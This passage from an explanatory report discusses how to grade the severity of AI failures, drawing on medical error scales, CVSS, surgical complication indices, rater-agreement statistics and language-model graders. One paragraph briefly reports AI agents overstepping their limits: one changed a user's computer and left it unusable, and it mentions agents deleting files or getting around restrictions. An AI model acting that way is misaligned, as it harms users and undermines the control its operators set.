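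Its reliability depends heavily on the cases being classified. *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007) reports a kappa of 0.61 among 101 users of a US error-reporting system who sorted 27 written scenarios. Merging the nine categories into six raised kappa to 0.74. Giving some raters a step-by-step guide, on paper or on a computer, made no difference to agreement.

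Agreement was much lower on real hospital patients. In *Reliability of the assessment of preventable adverse drug events* (2008), five pharmacists and five physicians assessed 30 possible medication errors. Their kappa was 0.25 for the full index and 0.36 for the simpler question of whether the patient had suffered preventable harm. Each profession then discussed the cases and agreed on joint answers, but the kappa between the two groups' answers was still only 0.30. The raters also had to judge whether the error had caused the patient's problem, which added a second source of disagreement. The researchers suspect that the context of real cases was hard to assess.

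Researchers have adapted the index to grade potential harm. For *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, three senior neonatologists assumed that every prescribing error had reached the child and chose a category from C to I, so they didn't have to guess whether a nurse would have stepped in. The main analysis excluded any error that all three placed in different categories. A severity scale for AI shouldn't exclude disputed cases, since they may include some of the worst.

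Errors in simulations are probably the closest medical equivalent of a model failing a test, because there is no patient. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, five clinicians independently scored each error from 0 to 10, and the researchers averaged the scores. An average below 3 meant the error was minor, and one above 7 meant it was severe. An average varies less than one person's score but can hide disagreement. If two experts score an error 1 and three score it 8, the average of 5.2 makes it moderate, even though no expert gave it a moderate score.

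Training can help a small team a lot. Before the study in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* began, three pharmacists graded the same children's records and discussed their differences. They then reached a kappa of at least 0.76 on potential severity, and a perfect 1.0 when the researchers tested them again a year later. They had detailed guidelines and dealt with one kind of error. *Comparing the usability and reliability* (Taib, McIntosh and Caponecchia, 2012) likewise found that NCC MERP's classification was more reliable for medication errors than a general patient-safety classification. Both results favour writing separate guidance for each kind of AI system over one guide for everything from chatbots to cars.

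### Software flaws: eight small judgements instead of one large one

Security analysts grade flaws that attackers may never have used. Most use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A rater answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network and how much confidential data would be exposed, and a formula turns the answers into a base score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", and scores of 9.0 or above are "critical".

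Graders can still disagree after a large judgement is split into smaller ones, because some of the smaller ones are just as hard. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to grade common types of flaw. One question, called "scope", asks whether an attack on one component would affect others beyond its security boundary. For each of the five flaws tested, about 60% of users gave one answer and 40% the other. Their agreement was below 0.1 on Finn's coefficient, where 1 is perfect.

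Raters must also decide whether the victim has to do something for the attack to work. For example, some malicious code sits on a web page and runs when anybody opens it. Opening the page counts as doing something in the official examples, but only 58% of raters scored it that way.

Individual raters were also inconsistent over time. Nine months later, 59 of the users graded two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed the severity level of at least one. Of the 118 repeated grades, 51 (43%) differed from the original.

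Wunder and colleagues chose questions and flaws that cause arguments, so people may agree more about an average flaw. But they left out the three questions about how much damage an attack would do, because the answers depend so much on where the software runs. In comments, users complained about missing context 67 times for those three questions and 20 times for the three the study tested. The questions closest to severity may therefore be the least reliable. An earlier survey they cite covered every question in an older version of CVSS, and 38% of its evaluations differed in severity from those in the official US database.

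Two habits of these users are likely to recur with AI failures. One user claimed that an attacker would need physical access, without believing it, to force the score down to "low". Raters who work backwards like this are grading their overall impression, as one of the pancreatic surgeons did. Users were also reluctant to grade severity as "none". That is the correct grade under the rules for a server that reveals its version number, because this does no damage by itself, but only 9% of users chose it. Raters may need a reminder that "no credible harm" is an acceptable answer.

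Users who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but years of experience made no difference. About 30% of users had never read them. An AI scale should probably put its guidance on the grading form.

CVSS also has an optional environmental score, which adjusts the base score for where an organisation runs the software. Only 55% of the users worked with any of the optional scores, although 70% wanted to adapt the base score. For AI failures this adjustment should be mandatory, because the same model may write jokes in one product and medical notes in another.

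### Three AI scribes and 618 errors

AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and draft the notes. For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. No consultation involved a real patient, so any harm was hypothetical. Language models searched the 565 resulting notes for errors, and other model runs tried to refute each reported error. The 618 errors that survived appeared in 31% of the notes.

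Claude Opus 5 then graded 617 of these errors on a three-level rubric. It rated 476 "critical" (the error would plausibly change clinical action or safety), 140 "supporting" (the error makes the record worse but doesn't change what happens next) and one "peripheral" (the error has no plausible consequence).

Two clinicians graded separate samples without seeing the model's grades. They matched the model's grade in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Because 77% of all the errors were critical, answering "critical" every time would also have matched about 25 of 32, if the samples had the same mix. Only one error in the whole set was peripheral, so a two-grade gap was almost impossible.

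A third check is more informative because it used facts from all three grades. One of the study's authors, a physician, graded 20 facts that were missing from notes and matched the rubric's machine graders on 14, with a weighted kappa of 0.63. This agreement is reasonable, but the sample was small and the physician had written the rubric.

The checks also disagree on whether the rubric leans high or low:

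| Rater | Material | Same grade | Rater graded higher | Rater graded lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician author | 20 errors from the scribes | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Independent clinician | 12 other errors from the scribes | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Physician author | 20 missing facts | 14 | 2 | 4 |

The two clinicians leaned in opposite directions, but they never graded the same error, so the difference could come from the clinicians or from the errors each graded. Having both grade the same few dozen errors would help show which. Fox and colleagues, who sell evaluation tools but tested none of their own here, do not claim a lean in either direction.

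The study also shows how much the mix of grades depends on what counts as an error. The same model confirmed 9% of a sample of suspected errors under strict instructions and 79% under lenient ones. The strict standard excludes trivial errors before grading, which is one reason so many of the 618 are critical. A developer could therefore raise or lower its share of critical failures by changing this standard, without changing its product.

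Models that grade potential harm can also miss serious cases. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared several models' ratings of how chatbots handled suicide risk with clinicians' ratings. The models identified between 77% and 85% of the cases that the clinicians' consensus rated as "high potential for harm". A model could reasonably sort a large batch of failures, but people should check a sample of those it grades as mild.

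### What a review of a clinical AI failure records

Surgeons discuss deaths and complications at regular morbidity and mortality conferences, which aim to learn from a case without blaming anyone. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes such conferences for clinical AI, including near misses. The clinician who reports a failure records the tool, the prompt, the output, what a safe output would have been, the potential harm and how the failure was discovered. Investigators add the model version and activity logs if they can get them. The review can treat missing logs as a weakness to correct.

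Reviewers then classify the failure by its trigger, its mechanism, its effect on care and the corrective action. In one example, an AI tool accepts a wrong label on a pill bottle and recommends methotrexate every day instead of every week. Two reviewers applied the four categories to five such cases and agreed on all 20 classifications. Judging by their initials, both seem to have helped write the proposal, so outside reviewers may well agree less often.

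The proposal describes potential harm in words and has no severity grades. It also uses one field for both harm that occurred and harm that could have occurred if someone had acted on the output, and two fields would be better. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of primary care in Africa, records the risk in each piece of unsafe advice and then, separately, whether follow-up data showed that a patient came to harm.

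### A procedure for grading potential harm

The procedure below borrows from these fields. Nobody has tested it.

1. **Fix the deployment setting.** Write down who uses the system, what it can do without approval and which checks stand between its output and the people it could harm.
2. **State the typical outcome and the worst credible one.** Grade each on the ladder for actual harm, with a "P" for potential in front, or write "none". An outcome is credible if it needs at most one further ordinary mistake or missed check.
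3. **Record how far the failure got.** It may have stayed in a test, produced an output that nobody used, led to an action, or reached a person without harming them.
4. **Record what stopped it.** This could be a built-in safeguard, a person, luck or the fact that it was only a test.
5. **Keep P grades out of any total for actual harm.** If the same fault later hurts somebody, open a new case with an ordinary grade and link the two.

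Raters need both the worst outcome and the typical outcome in step 2. If they grade only the worst, nearly every medical error counts as a possible death, and the grades no longer distinguish minor errors from serious ones. Grading only the typical outcome makes a fault that is usually harmless but occasionally fatal look trivial.

The limit of one further mistake is arbitrary, but it gives two raters something to count. It works badly when checks fail together, as can happen when one exhausted doctor is responsible for two of them, so raters should count such checks as one.

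The answers to steps 3 and 4 are mostly factual, so they should be more reliable than the P grade. They also help rank failures with the same grade. A failure that caused no harm only because of luck usually needs attention before one that a safeguard stopped.

The setting matters especially for AI agents, which act through tools such as a browser or a command line. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer that changed the system and left the machine unusable. The same commands would have done almost no harm on a disposable test machine. A developer that publishes severity levels for unwanted agent behaviour, such as deleting files or getting around a restriction, should therefore state what permissions it assumes the agent has at each level. Raters could also use information about an agent's tools, which Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep, to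 judge what else the agent could have done.

### One invented allergy in two settings

One of the scribes in the study by Fox and colleagues invented an aspirin allergy. The patient had chest pain, and the answer to the doctor's question about allergies was inaudible on the recording. The note still listed a definite allergy, which could lead doctors to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. The table gives this error's grade in two hypothetical settings.

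| | Family doctor's practice | Emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| What the scribe can do | Draft a note, but not change the allergy list | Write straight to the allergy list, which blocks prescriptions |
| Who checks it | The doctor who heard the patient's answer | A different doctor, who sees only the block |
| Typical outcome | The doctor deletes the line: none | The doctor asks again and staff correct the list: P2 |
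| Worst credible outcome | The doctor misses it, and the patient later needs an appointment to rule out the allergy: P3 | The doctor trusts the block, and the patient goes without aspirin and dies: P6 |
| How far it got | Test only | Test only |
| What stopped it | There was no real patient | There was no real patient |

The patient in the family practice could also die, but only if the doctor missed the line and an emergency team then trusted an old note over the allergy list. That takes two further mistakes, so death is not a credible outcome under the rule.

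A second rater could object to the "none" in the first column, because doctors may sign notes without reading them closely. Fox and colleagues did not measure how many errors doctors catch. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which introduces a test of how often AI advice could harm patients, warns that accurate models can make people less likely to notice the remaining errors. The typical grade could therefore get worse as the scribe improves, even though errors would become rarer. A clinic could settle the objection by planting a few false allergies in practice notes and counting how many its doctors find.

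A company that tests a general-purpose model before release often doesn't know where customers will use it. It could grade each failure as if it happened in the most exposed setting its terms of use allow, and name that setting next to the grade. If the company later bans that use, it can lower the grade, but only if it enforces the ban.

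## Combine several harms and many victims

Suppose a health insurer's AI agent wrongly cancels one patient's treatment, and the patient ends up in hospital. The same fault overcharges 4,000 customers by $20 each and exposes the contact details of a million others. On the illustrative ladder, the patient's harm is grade 4, the overcharge is grade 2 and the exposed details are grade 1. If the insurer reports only the worst grade, the record looks the same as if the agent had harmed only the patient.

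Surgeons face a smaller version of this problem when one patient has several complications. *The use of a novel complication reporting system* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that 18 of 99 patients with complications after prostate surgery had more than one. It points out that hospitals usually record only the worst complication, and that you can't tell from the grades alone whether two grade II complications are worse than one grade III.

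### One number for one patient

*The comprehensive complication index* (Slankamenac, Graf and colleagues, 2013) proposed a score from 0 (no complications) to 100 (death) that includes every complication a patient has. It weights each Clavien-Dindo grade using ratings of 30 complications by 472 people. That matches the combined number of patients and physicians in the 2011 survey by Slankamenac and colleagues, so the weights seem to leave out the nurses who also took part.

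For each grade, the researchers multiplied the patients' median rating by the physicians'. Medians of 50 and 55, for instance, would give 2,750, the weight of grade IIIa. The score is then half the square root of the summed weights:

CCI = √(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / 2

| Grade | Weight | Score if it is the only complication |
|---|---|---|
| I | 300 | 8.7 |
| II | 1,750 | 20.9 |
| IIIa | 2,750 | 26.2 |
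| IIIb | 4,550 | 33.7 |
| IVa | 7,200 | 42.4 |
| IVb | 8,550 | 46.2 |
| V (death) | None | 100 |

A patient who needs two separate drains under local anaesthetic has two grade IIIa complications. Their weights add up to 5,500, and half the square root of that gives a score of 37.1. A patient who needs one operation under general anaesthetic has a worse grade of complication (IIIb) but a lower score, 33.7. Two grade II complications score 29.6, which is above one IIIa but below one IIIb.

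The square root mostly undoes the multiplication, bringing a single complication back to roughly the scale on which people rated it. Halving the result leaves room for further complications. Each extra complication adds less than the one before. The first IIIa complication adds 26.2 points, the second 10.9 and the third 8.3.

The square root affects averages but not which of two patients ranks higher, since ranking depends only on the summed weights. If two patients have one IIIa complication each, their average score is 26.2. If one has both complications and the other has none, the average is 18.5. The same complications therefore look worse when they are spread across more patients. The index's developers chose the square root largely because it gave scores a nearly normal distribution, not because anyone had judged that spreading harm makes it worse.

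### The value judgements in the weights

The weights imply that 29 grade I complications are worse than one grade IVb complication, the failure of several organs. The raters never made that comparison. In the 2011 survey, the median rating for grade IVb was less than five times the one for grade I. The weights multiply two sets of ratings, which raises the ratio to 28.5. Adding up the ratings instead would have ranked five grade I complications above one IVb, so the ranking depends on the arithmetic as well as the ratings.

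Death gets a score of 100 by rule, because the survey's scenarios stopped at grade IVb. A single IVb complication, the worst that a patient can survive, scores less than half of that. But *Reporting and Grading of Complications in Urological Surgery* notes that a living patient with enough complications can score more than 100. Five IVb complications would be enough.

The weights also depend on who gave the ratings. All the patients came from one Zurich hospital and answered before having any operation there. Only 73 of the 227 had ever had a postoperative complication, so most were imagining the harm. When some of the raters repeated the survey, patients were less consistent than physicians (intraclass correlation 0.71 versus 0.87).

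The evidence on whether combined scores match people's judgments is mixed. In the 2013 study, the CCI correlated strongly (0.94) with patients' ratings of single and multiple complications. But *Development and validation of a new score for measuring post-operative complications* (2018) argues that the CCI scores combinations too high. Its researchers asked 49 experienced surgeons about nine sets of scenarios, and 281 of the 441 responses matched a rival score, against 143 for the CCI. The researchers had designed the rival score, so this is not a neutral test. Still, patients and surgeons may disagree about how much a second complication matters.

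### Whether the extra detail is worth having

The index usually tracks other outcomes better than the worst grade does. The American College of Surgeons' *Article Provides Systematic Review of Postoperative Complication Grading Scales* (2025) reports that it did so in 33 of 36 direct comparisons. Most of this evidence concerns length of hospital stay, which should rise with the number of complications almost regardless of their severity. The index correlates less strongly with patients' own reports of their health (−0.24 in the 2013 study). *How to measure quality of surgery as a component of multimodality treatment* reports that a Dutch trial in stomach cancer found the index took more work and had no clinically significant advantage.

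Supporters also say that trials using the index need fewer patients. Song and colleagues estimate 90 per group, against 305 for a trial that compares complication rates. But the estimate of 305 assumes a treatment that prevents 40% of complications, while the estimate of 90 assumes one that prevents nearly all of them, because it lowers the index by 2.94 points when the average score across all their patients was only about 2.96. By the same method, a trial would need roughly 550 patients per group to detect a 40% fall in the average score, so their data don't support the claim.

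People using a score also need to know how much a point matters. In *Beyond P Values*, published 12 years after the index, Abbassi, Pfister and colleagues compared the index with patients' questionnaires. They propose 12 points as the smallest average difference between treatments that matters to patients. Their nine estimates ranged from 6.1 to 22.2 points, and they rated none as highly certain.

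The result also depends on how raters count complications. *Comparative analysis of linear- and circular-stapled gastrojejunostomies in Roux-en-Y gastric bypass* counted several planned procedures to widen the same narrowed join as one complication. The 2024 recommendations of Abbassi and colleagues would count each procedure separately. Three such procedures score 26.2 under the first rule and 45.4 under the second, though the worst grade is IIIa under both. An AI index would depend just as heavily on its rules for what counts as a separate case.

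### What carries over to AI incidents

The surgical index combines the harms to one patient, and researchers average it over everyone who had the operation, including patients without complications. An AI incident has many victims, and often nobody knows how many people used the system unharmed. Averaging over the victims alone would absurdly lower an incident's score whenever investigators found more people with minor harm.

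Fixing death at 100 doesn't carry over well from individual patients to incidents either, because an incident would score 100 whether it killed one person or fifty.

The index is a better model for one victim with several harms, such as a man who spends two days in custody because of a false match and then loses his job. But nobody has produced weights for such harms. Researchers could repeat the Zurich survey with scenarios about fraud, wrongful arrest and leaked medical records, and include respondents who have experienced them. They would also have to decide who should replace the physicians as raters, since no single profession deals with all of these harms.

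The table shows the insurer's incident reported in four ways. For the single index, each grade counts three times as much as the one below, so the weights for grades 1 to 6 are 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 and 243.

| Method | Result | What a reader can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Worst grade alone | 4 | The other 1,004,000 victims |
| Profile by harm type | Physical 4, financial 2, privacy 1 | How many people suffered each harm |
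| Grade per victim, with counts | One person at grade 4, 4,000 at grade 2, a million at grade 1 | What kind of harm it was |
| Single index | 1,012,027 | Whether anybody was badly hurt |

The hospitalized patient contributes 27 points to an index of more than a million. Even if the patient had died, the total would have risen by only 0.02%. Taking the square root of the total would shrink the index, but the patient's share of the underlying sum would stay the same. Steeper weights would help, but in any sum with fixed weights, enough trivial harms can outweigh a death.

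A profile grades each harm category separately, as the MIT tracker already does, which avoids comparing unlike harms. But one person can appear in several categories, for example by losing savings to a scam and then becoming depressed, so adding up the categories can overcount victims.

### Two incidents in opposite order

Suppose an automated car kills one pedestrian, a grade 6 harm. In another incident, a facial recognition system leads police to hold 40 innocent people for two days, a grade 4 harm to each.

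| Rule | Crash | Wrongful arrests | Ranked worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst grade | 6 | 4 | Crash |
| Sum, with each grade worth 3 times the one below | 243 | 1,080 | Arrests |
| Sum, with each grade worth 10 times the one below | 100,000 | 40,000 | Crash |

A regulator could defend the first rule by arguing that no number of short detentions makes up for a life, or equally defend the second by arguing that 40 people matter more than one. The third rule adds up harm as the second does, but ranks the two incidents in the opposite order. The order changes when each grade is worth about 6.3 times the one below, because the incidents are two grades apart and 6.3 squared is about 40. Better data on the two incidents would not settle whether the right multiple is 5 or 8.

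This is a good reason to record the harms separately and let readers combine them as needed. Each record could list the harm types, the grades within each type and the number of people at each grade. Readers could use this list to find the worst grade or calculate an index. If the record held only an index, they couldn't recover these details. A short public summary could give the worst grade and the number of people who suffered it, such as "4, one person".

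Exact victim counts are often missing, so raters could use bands (1, 2 to 10, 11 to 100 and so on), with "unknown" for cases where the evidence doesn't support even a band. Harm to a whole population without identifiable victims would need its own line. Anyone who publishes a combined index should also publish its weights and check whether the ranking holds under other reasonable weights.

### Indices for whole databases

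Two overlapping groups of researchers have tried to combine harm data across many incidents to find which types of harm deserve attention first. For AI Harmonics, Vei and colleagues used 816 expert annotations of AIAAIC incidents to count how often each type of harm affected each of nine groups of people. They ranked the groups by severity, from artists and content creators (lowest) to the general public (highest).

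Their measure, AIH, is the area under a curve, but it works out to a simple formula:

AIH = (average rank − 0.5) / number of ranks

Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harm lowest, at 0.51. However, the ranks describe who was harmed and don't measure how badly, so an artist's death would count for less than a minor nuisance to the public.

Vei and colleagues stress that their order of groups is only an illustration, but the results depend heavily on it. They show that political and economic harm could score anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86 under other orders. It scores near the top of that range because it mostly affects the groups they ranked highest. They also found that the ranking of harm types barely changed when they swapped neighbouring groups up to five times. The ranking is therefore stable under small changes to the order, but a reader who disagrees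 that artists belong at the bottom would want a larger change, which this test doesn't cover.

The second attempt, *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, uses grades of actual incidents from the MIT tracker. Each incident has ratings for ten types of harm and for three routes by which the harm arose (direct, indirect and inferred). The paper first calculates AIH for each route, then uses Lorenz zonoids and related Gini indices. The zonoids extend economists' curves for income inequality to several dimensions, and the indices measure how unevenly the ratings fall across the five grades.

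| Harm type | AIH, direct harm | Concentration (relative distance-Gini) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 (highest of ten) | 0.359 (lowest of ten) |
| Physical | 0.273 | 0.438 |
| Environmental | 0.250 (lowest of ten) | 0.461 (highest of ten) |

The two measures put these harm types in opposite order because nearly every incident has an environmental rating of 1, the grade for negligible or no harm. That makes the average low and the concentration close to its maximum of 0.462, which it would reach if every rating were in the same grade, whether "negligible" or "catastrophic". The researchers warn that high concentration doesn't by itself mean greater severity, but they still suggest that it may help to identify priorities for mitigation. For environmental harm, high concentration mainly reflects how little of that harm is in the database.

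AIH is easier to interpret, but because it is an average, it mixes how often a harm occurs with how bad it is. Physical harm gets a low score partly because most incidents in the database involve no injury. Averaging ranks also treats every step between grades as equal, although both papers present AIH as a way to avoid that assumption.

Comparing harm types in this way assumes that a grade is equally bad in every category, which isn't true of the tracker's grades. The second paper also takes those grades as given, despite the low agreement between human reviewers in the tracker's pilot.

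## Test whether raters agree, and repair the scale where they do not

The illustrative ladder, its P grades and the MIT tracker still need a proper test of whether raters agree. Most of the work is choosing the cases and finding out afterwards why raters disagreed.

### Designing the study

Medical researchers have a 15-item checklist for studies of rater agreement, the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS). Its items include which raters the study is meant to represent, how the researchers chose the cases and whether the raters worked independently. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* advises teams to settle the basic questions before they start, because the answers determine what data they need.

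The team should first choose the incidents that raters will grade. A random sample of AI incidents would probably contain many scams and few deaths, so the team should sort incidents roughly by grade and harm type, then draw at random from each group. Oster, Carney and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*, sampled this way from 19,498 breast biopsies. They sorted the biopsies into 20 groups by diagnosis, age and breast density, and took extra cases of two diagnoses that pathologists find difficult. Earlier research had found that pathologists misclassified one of these more than half the time. The extra hard cases make a test set unlike everyday work, so an AI team should adjust for them in its analysis, as Oster and colleagues planned to do.

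Next, the team should give every rater the same file of saved reports, with a cut-off date, and not allow them to search for more. Otherwise one rater might find a later article about a death that another missed, and the study would partly measure how well people search. Raters do search in real use, so agreement will probably be lower than in the study. The team could measure the difference with a smaller second test in which raters collect their own evidence.

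Raters should come from the organisations and professions that will use the scale, such as a regulator, a company's safety team, an incident database, a hospital and a law firm. Colleagues may share grading habits, as the pancreatic surgeons perhaps did. Raters should get only the training that ordinary users will get.

Raters then grade alone, in random order, without seeing anyone else's grades. For each case they record the grade, the passages they relied on and how sure they are. Oster and colleagues also asked their experts to mark borderline cases and say whether they would have wanted a second opinion, which helps to find weak boundaries later. Each rater should grade perhaps 20 cases again a month later, to show how consistent their own grades are.

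Raters may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Oster and colleagues suggest that the ideal would be to hide test cases in ordinary work. An incident database could do this with fairly little effort by sending some new cases to two raters without telling either that the case is being rated twice.

### How many cases the study needs

*CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI* gives a formula for the 95% margin of error on kappa with two raters. Rearranged slightly, it is

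margin = 1.96 × √(Po × (1 − Po)) / ((1 − Pe) × √n)

Po is the observed agreement, Pe is the agreement expected by chance, and n is the number of cases. If two raters each use two grades equally often, Pe is 0.5. A kappa of 0.6 then means they agree on 80% of cases, because (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The 95% margin of error for kappa is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.5 × √n), or about 1.57 / √n.

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for raters who each call 90% of cases minor. Pe is then 0.82, and a kappa of 0.6 requires 92.8% agreement.

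| Cases | Margin, grades used evenly | Margin, 90% in one grade |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 250 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

With ten cases, a measured kappa of 0.6 could reflect anything from almost no real agreement to perfect agreement. Even that range is rough, because Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, warn that intervals like this work badly with two raters and fewer than 30 cases. For larger samples, the formula agrees well with other calculations. It gives 784 cases for a kappa of 0.70 with a margin of 0.05, the same number that *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* gives.

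The last column shows another reason to choose cases from every grade. A team using the usual mix of mostly mild incidents would need about 320 cases to get the same margin as 100 cases split evenly across the grades.

About 250 cases is a reasonable target for a first study. On a six-grade scale, that is about 40 cases per grade, so the figures for individual grades will be rough. At 15 minutes a case, each rater would need more than 60 hours, which is a lot to ask of a volunteer.

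Adding raters reduces the number of cases needed, but not by much. Vanbelle and colleagues calculate how many cases it takes to estimate an agreement rate of 80% to within five percentage points when about a third of cases are abnormal. Three raters need 144 cases and eight need 95, but the total number of gradings rises from 432 to 760. Adding cases therefore improves precision with less grading than adding raters does. Extra raters are still useful, because three people can't show how much grades vary across a profession. One compromise is to have all the raters grade a core of 50 cases and divide the rest among them.

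### Reporting more than one number

The report should give raw agreement, kappa and AC1 (or, for ordered grades, weighted kappa and AC2), each with its confidence interval. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, for example, reports 97% agreement among eight raters on one item, but a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.027. The study had too few exceptions to show whether raters could recognise them.

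An ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha is a good choice when there are three or more raters. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which tests a chatbot for students, reports it alongside Fleiss' kappa.

Agreement for each grade matters as much as overall agreement. Vanbelle and colleagues describe a measure called specific agreement, which is twice the number of cases that both raters put in a grade, divided by the total number of times the two raters used that grade. In the earlier example of 100 mostly minor cases, overall agreement was 90%. Specific agreement was 2 × 85 / (90 + 90) = 94% for minor cases but only 2 × 5 / (10 + 10) = 50% for major ones.

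The team should also compare each pair of raters. Vanbelle and colleagues use a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians judge 20 recordings of babies' heart rates. Pairs agree on 73% of recordings on average, and kappa is 0.45. One obstetrician calls 60% of recordings abnormal, while the others call 30% to 45% abnormal. Without that obstetrician, average agreement rises to 88% and kappa to 0.75. In a case like this, talking to the outlying rater may help more than rewriting the scale.

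"Unknown" needs its own row in the results. *Inter-rater reliability of a national acute stroke register* left that answer out when it calculated agreement on ordered grades. Leaving it out is convenient, but it excludes cases where one rater says "unknown" and another says grade 4. Those raters disagree about the evidence, which may be one of the most common disagreements for AI incidents.

Finally, the team should check how its software calculates the confidence interval for kappa. According to Vanbelle and colleagues, common statistics packages often calculate it as if the true kappa were zero, which tends to make the interval too narrow.

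### Finding out why raters disagreed

Suppose a benefits agency's AI tool wrongly stops a woman's payments, and she moves in with her sister. One rater chooses grade 2 on the ladder, because the agency corrected its decision. Another chooses grade 4, because she lost her home. There are at least three possible reasons:

| What they disagree about | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | One thinks her landlord evicted her, the other that she chose to move | Better records |
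| Definitions | Both think she couldn't pay the rent, but one doesn't count a stay with family as "loss of a home" | Sharper wording, such as "had to leave their main home for more than 30 days" |
| Values | Both think grade 2 fits the wording, but one wants a higher grade because a public agency let her down | A separate field for who caused the harm |

To find out whether a disagreement comes from the evidence, the scale's wording or the raters' values, the team can give both raters an agreed list of facts and let them grade again. If they now agree, the problem was the evidence. If not, the team can ask each rater to point to the words that decided the grade. Raters who read the words the same way and still want different grades probably disagree about values, and rewording the scale won't help. Some disputes will involve all three causes, but a tally of the main cause of each dispute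 is enough to decide what to fix first.

When better records don't exist, an honest rating gives both a known grade and a plausible one, as with other facts nobody can establish. Telling raters to assume the milder version would increase agreement, but only by hiding their uncertainty.

### Four repairs and what they cost

A decision flowchart replaces one large judgement with a series of questions. For the ladder, it could start with the worst outcome and stop at the first "yes":

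1. Did the person die? Grade 6.
2. Do they have a lasting disability, or did they spend more than five years in custody? Grade 5.
3. Was their life in danger, did they need urgent help, or did they lose their home, more than a year's income or more than 24 hours of freedom? Grade 4.
4. Did they need other outside help, or did they have a diagnosed injury or illness, intimate images in circulation or a loss of more than a month's income? Grade 3.
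5. Did they need the operator to put something right? Grade 2.
6. Did they suffer any other actual harm? Grade 1.

Question 2 leaves out the ladder's phrase about losses that no help can restore, because raters could read it too broadly. The flowchart keeps all six grades, so it loses little precision, but raters must still grade cases that fit none of the questions well. If raters save their answers, the team can see the question where their answers first differed. Hendriks and colleagues propose a flowchart for the pancreatic scale, along with grades that can't overlap. A flowchart may not improve agreement, since a step-by-step guide made no difference to agreement on medication errors.

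Merging grades is the quickest repair, but it loses the most information. It never lowers raw agreement, but it can lower kappa if the team merges the wrong pair. Suppose two raters agree on 45 minor and 45 moderate cases but split on ten others, with each rater choosing severe for five and moderate for the other five. Kappa is 0.82. If the team merges minor with moderate, raw agreement stays at 90% but kappa falls to −0.05, because the raters never agreed on a severe case. Merging moderate with severe would raise kappa to 1, but the scale would no longer separate the cases that may matter most. Letting raters record the finer grades and merging them only in published tables is usually better, because later researchers can then undo the merge.

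A library of graded cases shows raters where the boundaries between grades lie, without removing any grade from the scale. Each entry should include the reason for its grade, since a new case will rarely match an old one exactly. The evidence that a library helps is modest, as the small gain among the urologists in São Paulo showed. A library also gives whoever graded it a lot of influence over everybody else's grades. Any later test must exclude cases from the library.

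Central review is expensive, but it helps most where local grading is poorest, which in the Finnish hospitals was at the mildest grade. Erkkilä and colleagues also discussed 22 difficult scenarios at meetings with the hospitals' urologists, which produced something like a library as well. Central review makes grades more uniform without making the scale clearer. Sending a random tenth of the cases to two separate review groups would show whether the groups make the same corrections. To save money, reviewers could check every grade near an important boundary and only a sample of the others.

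Whichever repair it chooses, the team needs to test the revised scale on new cases, preferably with new raters. People who spent a day arguing about the old cases will agree on them next time, even if the repair did not improve the scale.

### Language models as raters

A language model can grade thousands of incidents, but it needs the same tests as a human rater and a few more. Most of the relevant research is on models that score essays, chatbot answers or test results, so it doesn't establish error rates for grading AI incidents.

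Another test is to have a model grade the same items more than once. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had three models each grade a set of chatbot answers three times, and each model's agreement with itself (Krippendorff's alpha) was only between 0.27 and 0.56. Setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero helps but doesn't always solve the problem. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), this cut the share of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for one model and from 13.9% to 7.9% for another.

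A model can score consistently and still be inaccurate. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice exam essays from 0 to 1,000. Most models were quite consistent with themselves, but the harshest gave scores 219 points lower on average than the most lenient. The models' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation alone would not have revealed this difference in harshness. Averaging repeated scores from one model made them more stable but no more accurate.

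Updates to the grading model can cause the same problem over time. When Sunkavalli switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, the average score fell by 133 points on the same essays. A similar switch in an incident tracker could look like a sudden change in how much harm AI causes. Grading a fixed set of cases again with every new model takes little work and can reveal these shifts. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays would usually have been enough to detect four of the five version changes studied, while the smallest change needed about 100.

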